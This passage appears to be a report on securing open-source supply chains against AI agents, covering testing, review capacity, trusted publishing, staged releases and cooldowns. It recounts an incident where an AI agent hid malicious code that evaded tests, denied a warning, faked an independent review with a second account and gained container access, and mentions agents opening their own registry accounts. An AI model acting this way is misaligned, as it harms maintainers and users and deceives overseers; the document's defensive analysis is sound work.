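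These figures are also optimistic, because a broken dependent reveals the fault only if its tests run the broken part. If one in five broken dependents has such tests, a fault that breaks 1% of dependents is as hard to find as one that breaks 0.2%, and 300 tests find it 45% of the time. Testing the 300 most popular dependents instead protects more users per test, but the formula doesn't apply because they aren't a random sample. I expect most maintainers would want to test some popular dependents and some random ones. Neither group includes companies' private projects, which the maintainers can't see.

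### Comparing old and new behaviour

Another check runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and lists every difference in their results. Nobody has to write down the right answers, because the old version's results serve as the baseline.

For datefold, the fictional date library whose agent fixed a bug with 29 February, a program could compare the old and new versions on every date from 1 January 1900 to 31 December 2100. That range has 73,414 dates, including 49 leap days. If the fix does only what it should, the results will differ on exactly those 49 days. Any other difference would need an explanation. A reviewer can understand this result in a minute, while most date-handling code takes longer to understand.

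The method depends on the choice of inputs. Random text would almost never end in "example.com", so it wouldn't expose the weakened host check. Slightly altering real inputs, such as by deleting a dot or adding a letter, would probably expose it. Sumner's team now runs a fuzzer, a program that searches for inputs that cause failures, on Bun's parsers around the clock. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 pull requests. But a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the weakened host check, which gives a wrong answer without crashing.

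The comparison should include what the package does besides returning a result. If a date library starts opening network connections or reading the user's environment variables, the maintainers need to know why, even if every date it returns is correct.

### Triggers that no test exercises

All these checks depend on the fault appearing when the code runs in a fairly ordinary way. An attacker can evade them by making malicious code activate only on a particular date, on a particular machine or in a particular application, as the event-stream attacker did.

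The formula uses the share of dependents whose tests reveal the fault. If no test exercises the trigger, that share is zero and 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ is zero for any n, so testing all 19,000 dependents would be no better than testing one.

Comparing behaviour has the same problem, because it reveals the triggered behaviour only if one of the inputs satisfies the trigger. If the trigger is a single secret 64-bit number, a program trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try every possible value.

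The trigger and the code it activates must still be somewhere in the package or in something the package loads, so reviewers are more likely to find them by reading the change than by running it. A program can flag likely places to look, such as new dependencies, encoded text, unexplained binary files, network calls and changes to the build, but it can't show that everything else is safe.

### Rebuilding the release from its source

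Reading the source protects users only if the release is built from that source. To check this, someone fetches the exact commit, builds the package on a clean machine with the same versions of the build tools, and compares the hashes of the result with those of the files intended for release. If the hashes differ, a program can unpack both archives and list the differences.

Many differences are harmless, such as a date recorded during the build or files packed in a different order. They're still worth eliminating, because an unexplained difference is hard to spot among two hundred routine ones, and the xz attacker relied on that difficulty.

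After an agent changes a package, the package should be rebuilt on a machine the agent can't write to, using build instructions a person has approved. Otherwise the agent could change the original and rebuilt copies in the same way. A compromised build tool could also put the same malicious code into both. The copies can match even if the source is unsafe, so this check can't replace review.

### A reviewer who did not direct the agent

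Someone who has directed an agent already knows what the change is supposed to do and has read the agent's explanations, so they can easily see what they expect to see. A reviewer who starts with the changed lines and the list of behavioural differences is more likely to ask why a line is there.

Sumner used a version of this idea with the agents that translated Bun. One agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. They caught real errors, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. But they missed the 19 regressions, and because all the agents were copies of Claude, they may have been prone to overlooking the same errors. A change to a widely used package should have at least one human reviewer.

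In July 2026, human readers stopped a malicious change that an agent had proposed to a real open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running hacking exercises with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of a few connected sequences.

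In the most serious incident, an agent running Mythos 5 mistakenly thought a public GitHub project was connected to its exercise and opened a pull request containing hidden malicious code. According to The Hacker News, the pull request also fixed a real bug, and the agent had designed the hidden code not to run in automated tests. Passing tests would have made the change look safer than it was. The tests never ran, because GitHub was holding them until a maintainer approved the first-time contributor.

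SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, drawing on Reuters, identifies the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the test. After Demir publicly warned the maintainer, the agent denied his claim, altered the code and used a second account to say that another user had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to wait a few minutes so that the second account would look independent. Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in isolation, examined it with Claude's help and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

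Approval means little if nobody knows who gave it. A forge can require approval from a named maintainer, so that praise from a new account doesn't count towards the decision. Testing suspicious code also requires care. When Demir ran another of the agent's scripts in a container, the agent briefly gained access to the container, which it could not have done if the container had had no network connection.

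The institute's own boundary failed. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. An allowlist that permitted only those downloads would probably have stopped the agent before any maintainer had to read its code. The institute now plans tighter network controls and live monitoring. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance".

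This was an unusual test, and the institute can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere or how far the agent understood that its targets were real. The case shows that careful readers can catch such a change, but not how often they would, since a malicious change that everyone missed wouldn't appear in a report like this one.

### More changes than people can read

The port of Bun shows that agents can produce code much faster than a person can read it. In 11 days, it turned 535,496 lines of Zig into a change that added just over a million lines. At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read the change once, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner read much of the code himself and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, but he couldn't have read it all before merging.

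Sumner measured whether Bun still passed its tests, how fast it ran and how much memory it used. The new version may also be more secure. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that used to crash Bun, although about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. Anthropic's own security tool reviewed the code 11 times, and the team dealt with its findings, but Sumner doesn't say how many there were or how serious they were. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he reports no outside security review. It is unknown how many security checks the translation weakened.

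Bun was also a favourable case because the old program defined what the new one should do, whereas an agent adding a feature has no earlier version of that feature to compare against.

In ordinary company work, individual changes are smaller but there are many more of them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company had told its staff to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers can't attribute all of this increase to AI, and their more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase.

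The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. If both figures use the same baseline, there were 310 later, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly a ninefold increase. People also reviewed more pull requests than before, about 211 instead of 89, but they couldn't keep up with the growth.

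The share of pull requests that undid earlier work declined slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, but they did not measure vulnerabilities. People undo a change when they notice something wrong with it, and nobody would have noticed the weakened host check unless someone had attacked it or looked for it.

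*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source repositories, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments there. A maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment, so the real share without human review is probably lower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people worked with AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. If safety were the main concern, those contributors' changes would probably get slower and closer review.

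The number of pull requests a person produces may affect review more than whether they use AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that pull requests made with AI were reviewed less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active users caused much of it. Among people running fleets of agents, the share of pull requests with human review was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had such agents, and later fell below 30%.

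Individual reviews don't necessarily get easier either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

Some of the new changes are security fixes. Agentic Autofix, which GitHub released as a public preview in July 2026, assigns an agent to a security alert. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), the agent reads the relevant files, proposes a fix and reruns CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known kinds of vulnerability. It then opens a draft pull request for a person to review. The agent usually produces a fix in two to four minutes.

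An agent that takes three minutes per fix could produce 20 an hour, while a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each can check only four. In *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), Help Net Security asked GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira about an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight, which would take that reviewer 500 hours. Oliveira answered that customers can group the fixes and set the pace, and should start with the flaws that attackers are most likely to reach. He also said that customers decide what gets merged, so reviewing the fixes remains their job.

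Oliveira reports that customers fixed their backlogs of alerts four times faster than people working without the tool, but this is GitHub's own figure and comes from the previous version, which only suggested fixes. It also counts closed alerts, and a fix can close an alert while introducing a different weakness. The agent also reruns the project's tests, but they have the limits already described. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* adds that the agent can't confirm fixes for alerts from custom or extended CodeQL searches, and that GitHub doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for other companies' alerts. Oliveira would rather measure whether the code contains fewer serious vulnerabilities over time, which is a better test but much harder to carry out.

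For a widely used package, the simplest approach is to limit an agent's open pull requests to the number reviewers can read, and have the agent wait when it reaches that limit. Automated checks can clear routine changes quickly, which leaves reviewers more time for changes to security checks, dependencies and build files.

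## Who may release a package, and when others install it, 2025 to 2026

A merged change reaches users only after someone uploads a new version and other people's machines install it. In 2025 and 2026, registries and package managers tightened the rules for both steps, largely because attackers kept publishing malware under names that people trusted.

### Stored tokens

The traditional publishing credential is a token, a secret string that a maintainer creates once and stores where the build can read it. The registry accepts the token from any machine until it expires or someone cancels it, so a valid token proves only that the uploader had a copy.

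On 19 May 2026, an attacker used a stolen PyPI token to publish three malicious versions of durabletask, a Python package from Microsoft. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found no matching commits in the project's GitHub repository and no release workflow run that day. The attacker had built the packages elsewhere and uploaded them directly, so reviewing every change to the repository would not have caught them.

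npm is phasing out its riskiest tokens, which let automated jobs publish without two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. GitHub, which runs npm, expects these tokens to stop publishing directly around January 2027. They will still be able to read private packages and submit a release for a person to approve.

### Trusted publishing, step by step

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with an identity that a build platform issues to a single job. It has been popular on PyPI since its launch there in 2023, according to PyPI. A release works like this:

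1. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and which workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, its job asks the build platform for a signed statement of identity, which names the repository, the workflow and the branch.
3. The job sends this statement to the registry.
4. The registry checks the signature and compares the details with the maintainer's settings.
5. If they match, the registry returns a short-lived credential for that package.
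6. The job uploads the new version, and the credential soon expires.

Datadog describes the maintainer's settings as a policy on who may publish and from where. According to Nesbitt, the credential on hex.pm, the registry for Elixir, lasts 15 minutes and can publish only one package.

This method leaves no lasting token for an agent to read or a malicious package to steal. The exchange proves that the upload came from a job matching the maintainer's settings, but not that someone with authority started the job or that the code is what the maintainers intended.

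The June worm exploited that gap at Red Hat. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that a workflow with the right file name could publish Red Hat's packages from any branch. The attackers used a maintainer's compromised account to push a fake release workflow to temporary branches, and npm accepted the packages it published. Protecting the main branch didn't help because the attackers never touched it. Accepting releases only from a protected branch would have blocked this route.

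If a release job installs dependencies while it has permission to request a publishing identity, a malicious dependency could request one too. The job that uploads the package should therefore install nothing and receive the finished files from a separate build job that can't request a publishing identity. A compromised build job could still pass it altered files.

Robert objects that trusted publishing works only with the large build platforms, which concentrates risk in a few providers. If a company keeps its agents on a private forge, the service that sends approved work out would need either a stored token or a release workflow on a platform the registry supports.

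### The npm flaw reported in October 2026

A registry also has to recognise the right repository. Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that the security company Bloom found npm identified a trusted GitHub repository by name instead of permanent ID. Names are a poor basis for trust because someone else can take a name after its owner renames or deletes the account. An attacker could exploit the flaw without stealing any credentials.

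GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem. Bloom had found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. That averages roughly 6,700 lifetime downloads per package, whereas the colors package had more than 20 million in a week. Most of the vulnerable packages were probably obscure, although a few could have been popular.

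Bloom also counted the packages that agents install, which came to about 70 a month on a typical company computer and up to about 350 on a developer's machine. This volume suggests that even obscure packages may get installed. The figures exclude transitive dependencies and come from a contributed article about Bloom's own research.

### What provenance proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which repository, commit and workflow produced a file. It lets a user check that a package came from the expected project's build. An upload like the durabletask one did not come from such a build, so someone comparing it with the project's earlier releases would notice the difference if those releases had provenance.

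PyPI made that comparison easier in November 2026 by adding a Security tab to project pages that shows the provenance of each release. Nesbitt reports that the pages also warn users when provenance is incomplete, has changed or has disappeared. A release has full provenance only if every file in it has an accepted attestation.

But malware can have accurate provenance. Microsoft (2026) analysed an attack on AsyncAPI, a set of tools for describing how programs exchange messages. The attacker exploited a vulnerable workflow to steal a bot's token and inserted hidden code into one source file per package. The project's own release workflow then published the packages with valid signatures. The provenance was accurate because the packages did come from commits in the project's repository, though the attacker had put those commits there.

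The malicious Red Hat packages also had valid provenance. The provenance correctly named the temporary branches, but according to Proulx, nobody checked them. A program that accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected those packages. This check would not stop an attacker who gets a commit onto main, or an agent that publishes malware from its own repository.

After an attack, investigators can use provenance to find which commit and workflow to examine, but a valid origin doesn't make the code safe.

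### Releases that wait for a person

With a staged release, a job uploads the finished package but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it. npm made this generally available on 22 May 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The job and the maintainer use different commands:

```bash
# The build job
npm stage publish

# A maintainer, on a device the agent can't reach
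npm stage download <stage-id>
npm stage approve <stage-id>
```

Staging works with any type of token and needs no 2FA, so automated jobs can run unattended, according to InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026). npm says that approving or rejecting a release does need 2FA. A project can also limit trusted publishing to staging, and npm then rejects the workflow's attempts to publish directly. An agent can then prepare an entire release but cannot make it public.

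Approval proves that someone passed the 2FA check for a maintainer's account, but not that they read the code. npm's *Staged publishing* describes a feature, still being rolled out, that lets users approve up to 100 package versions with a single 2FA check. Inspecting 100 versions for five minutes each would take more than eight hours, but approving them all takes a few clicks.

Attackers can also deceive the approver. In September 2025, attackers phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together had more than 2 billion weekly downloads. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer of widely used Node.js packages, describes a campaign in which someone posing as a professional contact asked him to install "review software" from a direct link. The campaign also targeted many other prominent maintainers. If an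 agent runs on a maintainer's laptop, the 2FA device should be separate, because an agent that can read the codes can approve its own release.

When someone stages a package that doesn't exist yet, npm immediately publishes a placeholder under its name, although the contents stay private. OpenAI's agents left messages in folder names, and an agent could also leave them in package names. Restricting the agent's credential to existing packages avoids this.

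hex.pm also offers staged releases, and uses them by default for new packages. A release that nobody approves expires after seven days. PyPI is waiting for a proposed standard, PEP 694, before it adds something similar.

Projects elsewhere can have their forge hold the release job until someone approves it, but a handover then has to include the right to approve releases. Nesbitt reports that after the Python project pip-tools moved to a new organisation, its releases still needed approval from a team at the old one until somebody changed the setting, though the delay did no harm.

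### npm 12 and PyPI's frozen releases

Controls on installers limit the damage when a bad release gets through. npm 12 became generally available in July 2026. GitHub's announcement is dated 7 July, while *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026) gives 8 July. This version turns off dependencies' install scripts by default and refuses dependencies from Git repositories or web addresses unless the user allows them. It also no longer automatically compiles packages that contain a certain build file, which was a less visible route for running code during installation.

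When a script is blocked, npm normally skips it with a warning and reports a successful install (Trent, 2026, *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). An agent may then waste time on a package that doesn't work because its build step never ran. The setting `strict-allow-scripts` makes the install fail instead, which is clearer for unattended work.

Blocking install scripts didn't stop the AsyncAPI malware, which started when a program imported the package. Python doesn't cleanly separate installing a package from running its code. Nesbitt notes that pip's security policy now says installing untrusted wheels has always been unsafe, because Python can load third-party code during installation.

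Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before then, a maintainer could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen credential could have added a malicious wheel to an old version, and a project that locked the version number but not the hashes might have installed it.

Since a code change on 8 July, PyPI has rejected new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). PyPI knew of no attack that had added files to an old release, but it revived the idea in March after attackers compromised two popular packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx. The main objection was that some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages (about 0.4%) had done this for Python 3.14 after the 14-day limit.

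In the forum discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI*, developers reported that the rule broke automated tests that repeatedly uploaded the same version to PyPI's test site. PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet, because it hasn't defined exactly when a release is closed. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker with a publishing credential from releasing a new version.

### Cooldowns and pnpm's skipped check

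A cooldown gives other people time to find a bad release before a project installs it. GitHub's *Dependabot supports configuration of a minimum package age* (2025) announced an optional cooldown for Dependabot, which opens pull requests to update dependencies. GitHub made a three-day cooldown the default on 14 July 2026, according to its *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Robert gives the details of cooldowns in pnpm and npm, Trent in pip, and Nesbitt in RubyGems.

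| Tool | Wait | Available or default since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 3 days by default | July 2026 | Update pull requests, except security fixes |
| pnpm | 24 hours by default | April 2026 | Installs |
| npm | Optional | February 2026 | Installs |
| pip | Optional | Version 26.1 | Installs |
| RubyGems' `gem` command | Optional | November 2026 | Installs |

Dependabot's cooldown doesn't apply to packages an agent installs itself. An agent that runs `npm install` can still get a release that is an hour old, unless npm or the package mirror has its own cooldown.

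A cooldown also has to apply to every install. A pnpm bug let installs skip the age check after a change of registry, which an attacker or a misled agent might make. Versions 12.22.0 and 11.28.13 fix the bug, according to Nesbitt. An operator can test the cooldown by requesting a release published the same day and confirming that the install fails, and should repeat the test after changing the settings.

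### Microsoft's agent-framework, 17 November 2026

On 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. The first appeared at 20:35 UTC, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, but the attacker could still publish. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded the second, which stayed up for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

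The malware collected passwords and cloud credentials and tried to obtain new ones from the build system. It ran whenever Python started in the affected environment, even if no program used agent-framework. The framework worked normally, so a project's tests would probably have passed. According to KBY Technologies, even uninstalling the package with pip ran the malware again, because pip is a Python program.

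TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour. That estimate fits the first version alone, and including the second brings the total to about 190. The true number could be quite different, because security scanners download new releases and many projects stay on older ones.

Both versions came from Microsoft's genuine PyPI account, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten*. The article also says lockfiles would not have protected users, which seems wrong for projects that had already locked the clean version 1.26.0.

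Nobody has explained publicly how the attacker got the right to publish. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* says none of the security companies' reports explain it, and KBY Technologies describes a compromised administrator account as an unconfirmed theory. At the end of November, Microsoft couldn't say when it would reopen the source repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. Until the route is known, nobody can say whether trusted publishing or a staged release would have stopped the attack, but a cooldown of even one hour would have kept out both versions.

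### Working out how long to wait

If a registry removes a malicious package one hour after its release, a one-day cooldown protects a project as well as a seven-day cooldown. The extra six days help only with malicious releases that take more than a day to discover. The following table applies three cooldown lengths to incidents from 2018 to 2026, assuming that the cooldown covered the relevant install.

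| Incident | Time before removal or discovery | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, first version | 31 minutes | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| chalk and debug | About 2 hours | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| colors | About 2 days | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| torchtriton | 5 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| xz | 33 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |
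| event-stream | 52 days | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided |

Torchtriton is the only incident that a seven-day cooldown would have blocked and a three-day cooldown would have missed, and it affected users of nightly builds, who are the least likely to want a delay. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* similarly defends three days with a review of 21 widely reported incidents, in most of which the malicious versions were available only briefly. A review of reported incidents can't include undiscovered malware, so it probably makes cooldowns look somewhat more effective than they are.

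GitHub lists compromised build systems among the attacks that a cooldown does little to prevent. That seems too pessimistic, because a cooldown's effectiveness depends on how soon someone notices the attack. Several of the 2026 worms' releases came from compromised builds, and security companies flagged some of them within the first hour.

Waiting to install new releases delays security fixes. Gemstash 2.9.0, which fixed a flaw with the maximum severity score, came out on 19 November. Anyone using RubyGems' seven-day option without an exception would have had to wait until 26 November to install it, while attackers could read about the flaw.

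A hypothetical company installs 1,000 new releases a year, and 1 in 10,000 releases is malicious but removed within a week. Waiting seven days before installing prevents an average of 0.1 bad installs a year. But if 20 of the releases are urgent fixes, and delaying each by a week carries a 1 in 200 chance of a break-in, the wait also causes an average of 0.1 break-ins a year. If a bad install and a break-in do equal damage, the company gains nothing by waiting. Exempting urgent fixes from the wait avoids those break-ins and still prevents nearly all the bad installs.

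An exemption for urgent fixes needs a reliable definition of one. Dependabot exempts updates that respond to published security advisories, so an attacker can't get a release exempted just by calling it a security fix. According to Nesbitt, the package manager pixi lets a project exempt particular security releases that somebody has vetted.

Cooldowns also depend on someone else examining the package first. For malware, that is often a security company that scans new releases without waiting for customers to install them, as in the agent-framework case, so cooldowns could still protect against malware even if every ordinary user waited. Ordinary bugs, however, often appear only in real projects. If everybody waited seven days, many of these bugs would appear on the eighth, so some projects have to try new releases earlier, preferably in a test environment.

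### Which control helps with which failure

| Control | Stolen credential | Agent with a new account | Compromised build | Faulty but authorised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | Leaves no long-lived token to steal | No effect | No effect, because the registry trusts the build | No effect |
| Provenance | Reveals an unusual origin, if someone checks | Shows where the package came from | Looks valid | Shows which commit to undo |
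| Staged release | Blocks it, unless the thief can also pass the 2FA check | No effect if the agent controls its own 2FA | Blocks it if the approver notices the change | Gives a person another chance to notice |
| No upload route from the agent's sandbox | Stops the agent from using the credential, but not an outside thief | Blocks the upload | No effect if the build runs elsewhere | No effect |
| Install scripts off | Stops code that runs through an install script | Same | Same | Rarely relevant |
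| PyPI's 14-day freeze | Protects older releases | No effect | Protects older releases | Keeps faulty files out of older releases |
| Cooldown | Works if someone finds the malware in time | Same | Same | Works if someone else meets the fault first, but also delays the correction |

The column for new accounts has the fewest effective controls. Claude Mythos 5 opened its own PyPI account, and the agents on RubyGems opened many. A registry's approval step offers little protection when the same agent publishes and approves the package. Blocking uploads from the sandbox is the appropriate control for this failure.

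The other weakness is a faulty but authorised change. Identity controls cannot detect the fault because the publisher is genuine and the build has not been tampered with. Someone has to catch it by reviewing the content before release, or find it before most people install the package.

### Automatic releases or a person's approval

One argument for letting agents release low-risk packages automatically is that if an agent prepares 40 routine releases a month, a maintainer may inspect the first few and approve the rest by habit. Approval then adds little except delay, and it could make a dangerous release look as though someone had checked it. An absent maintainer can also hold up a fix, and on hex.pm the staged fix would expire after a week.

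A project could limit automatic releases to small corrections in packages with few dependents, require that a rebuild from source match the package, and exclude any release that adds a dependency or changes the build. Because many installers now wait at least a day, a mistake might then reach very few people. This would still be possible after npm's changes for January 2027, because a trusted workflow can still publish directly if its settings allow it.

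The weak point is deciding which packages are low-risk. flatmap-stream was a minor package when event-stream began to depend on it, and millions of downloaders then received its malicious version. Counting dependents would also have missed the harm on RubyGems, where the agents' packages made other servers do work even though no one had chosen to install those packages.

Approval also takes little time. At ten minutes each, approving 40 releases a month takes less than seven hours, and a maintainer can approve an urgent fix within minutes of the agent staging it. In the Red Hat and AsyncAPI attacks, an automated workflow published the malware without a person approving each release. If npm had required approval, the attackers would also have had to deceive a maintainer or take over a 2FA device.

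Human approval is therefore the better default for public releases, as long as the agent submits few enough for someone to inspect. Automatic release suits trial versions on an internal registry, where a mistake stays inside the company and the operator can delete every copy. A project that can't find anyone to approve its public releases would do better to publish less often than to let the agent approve them.
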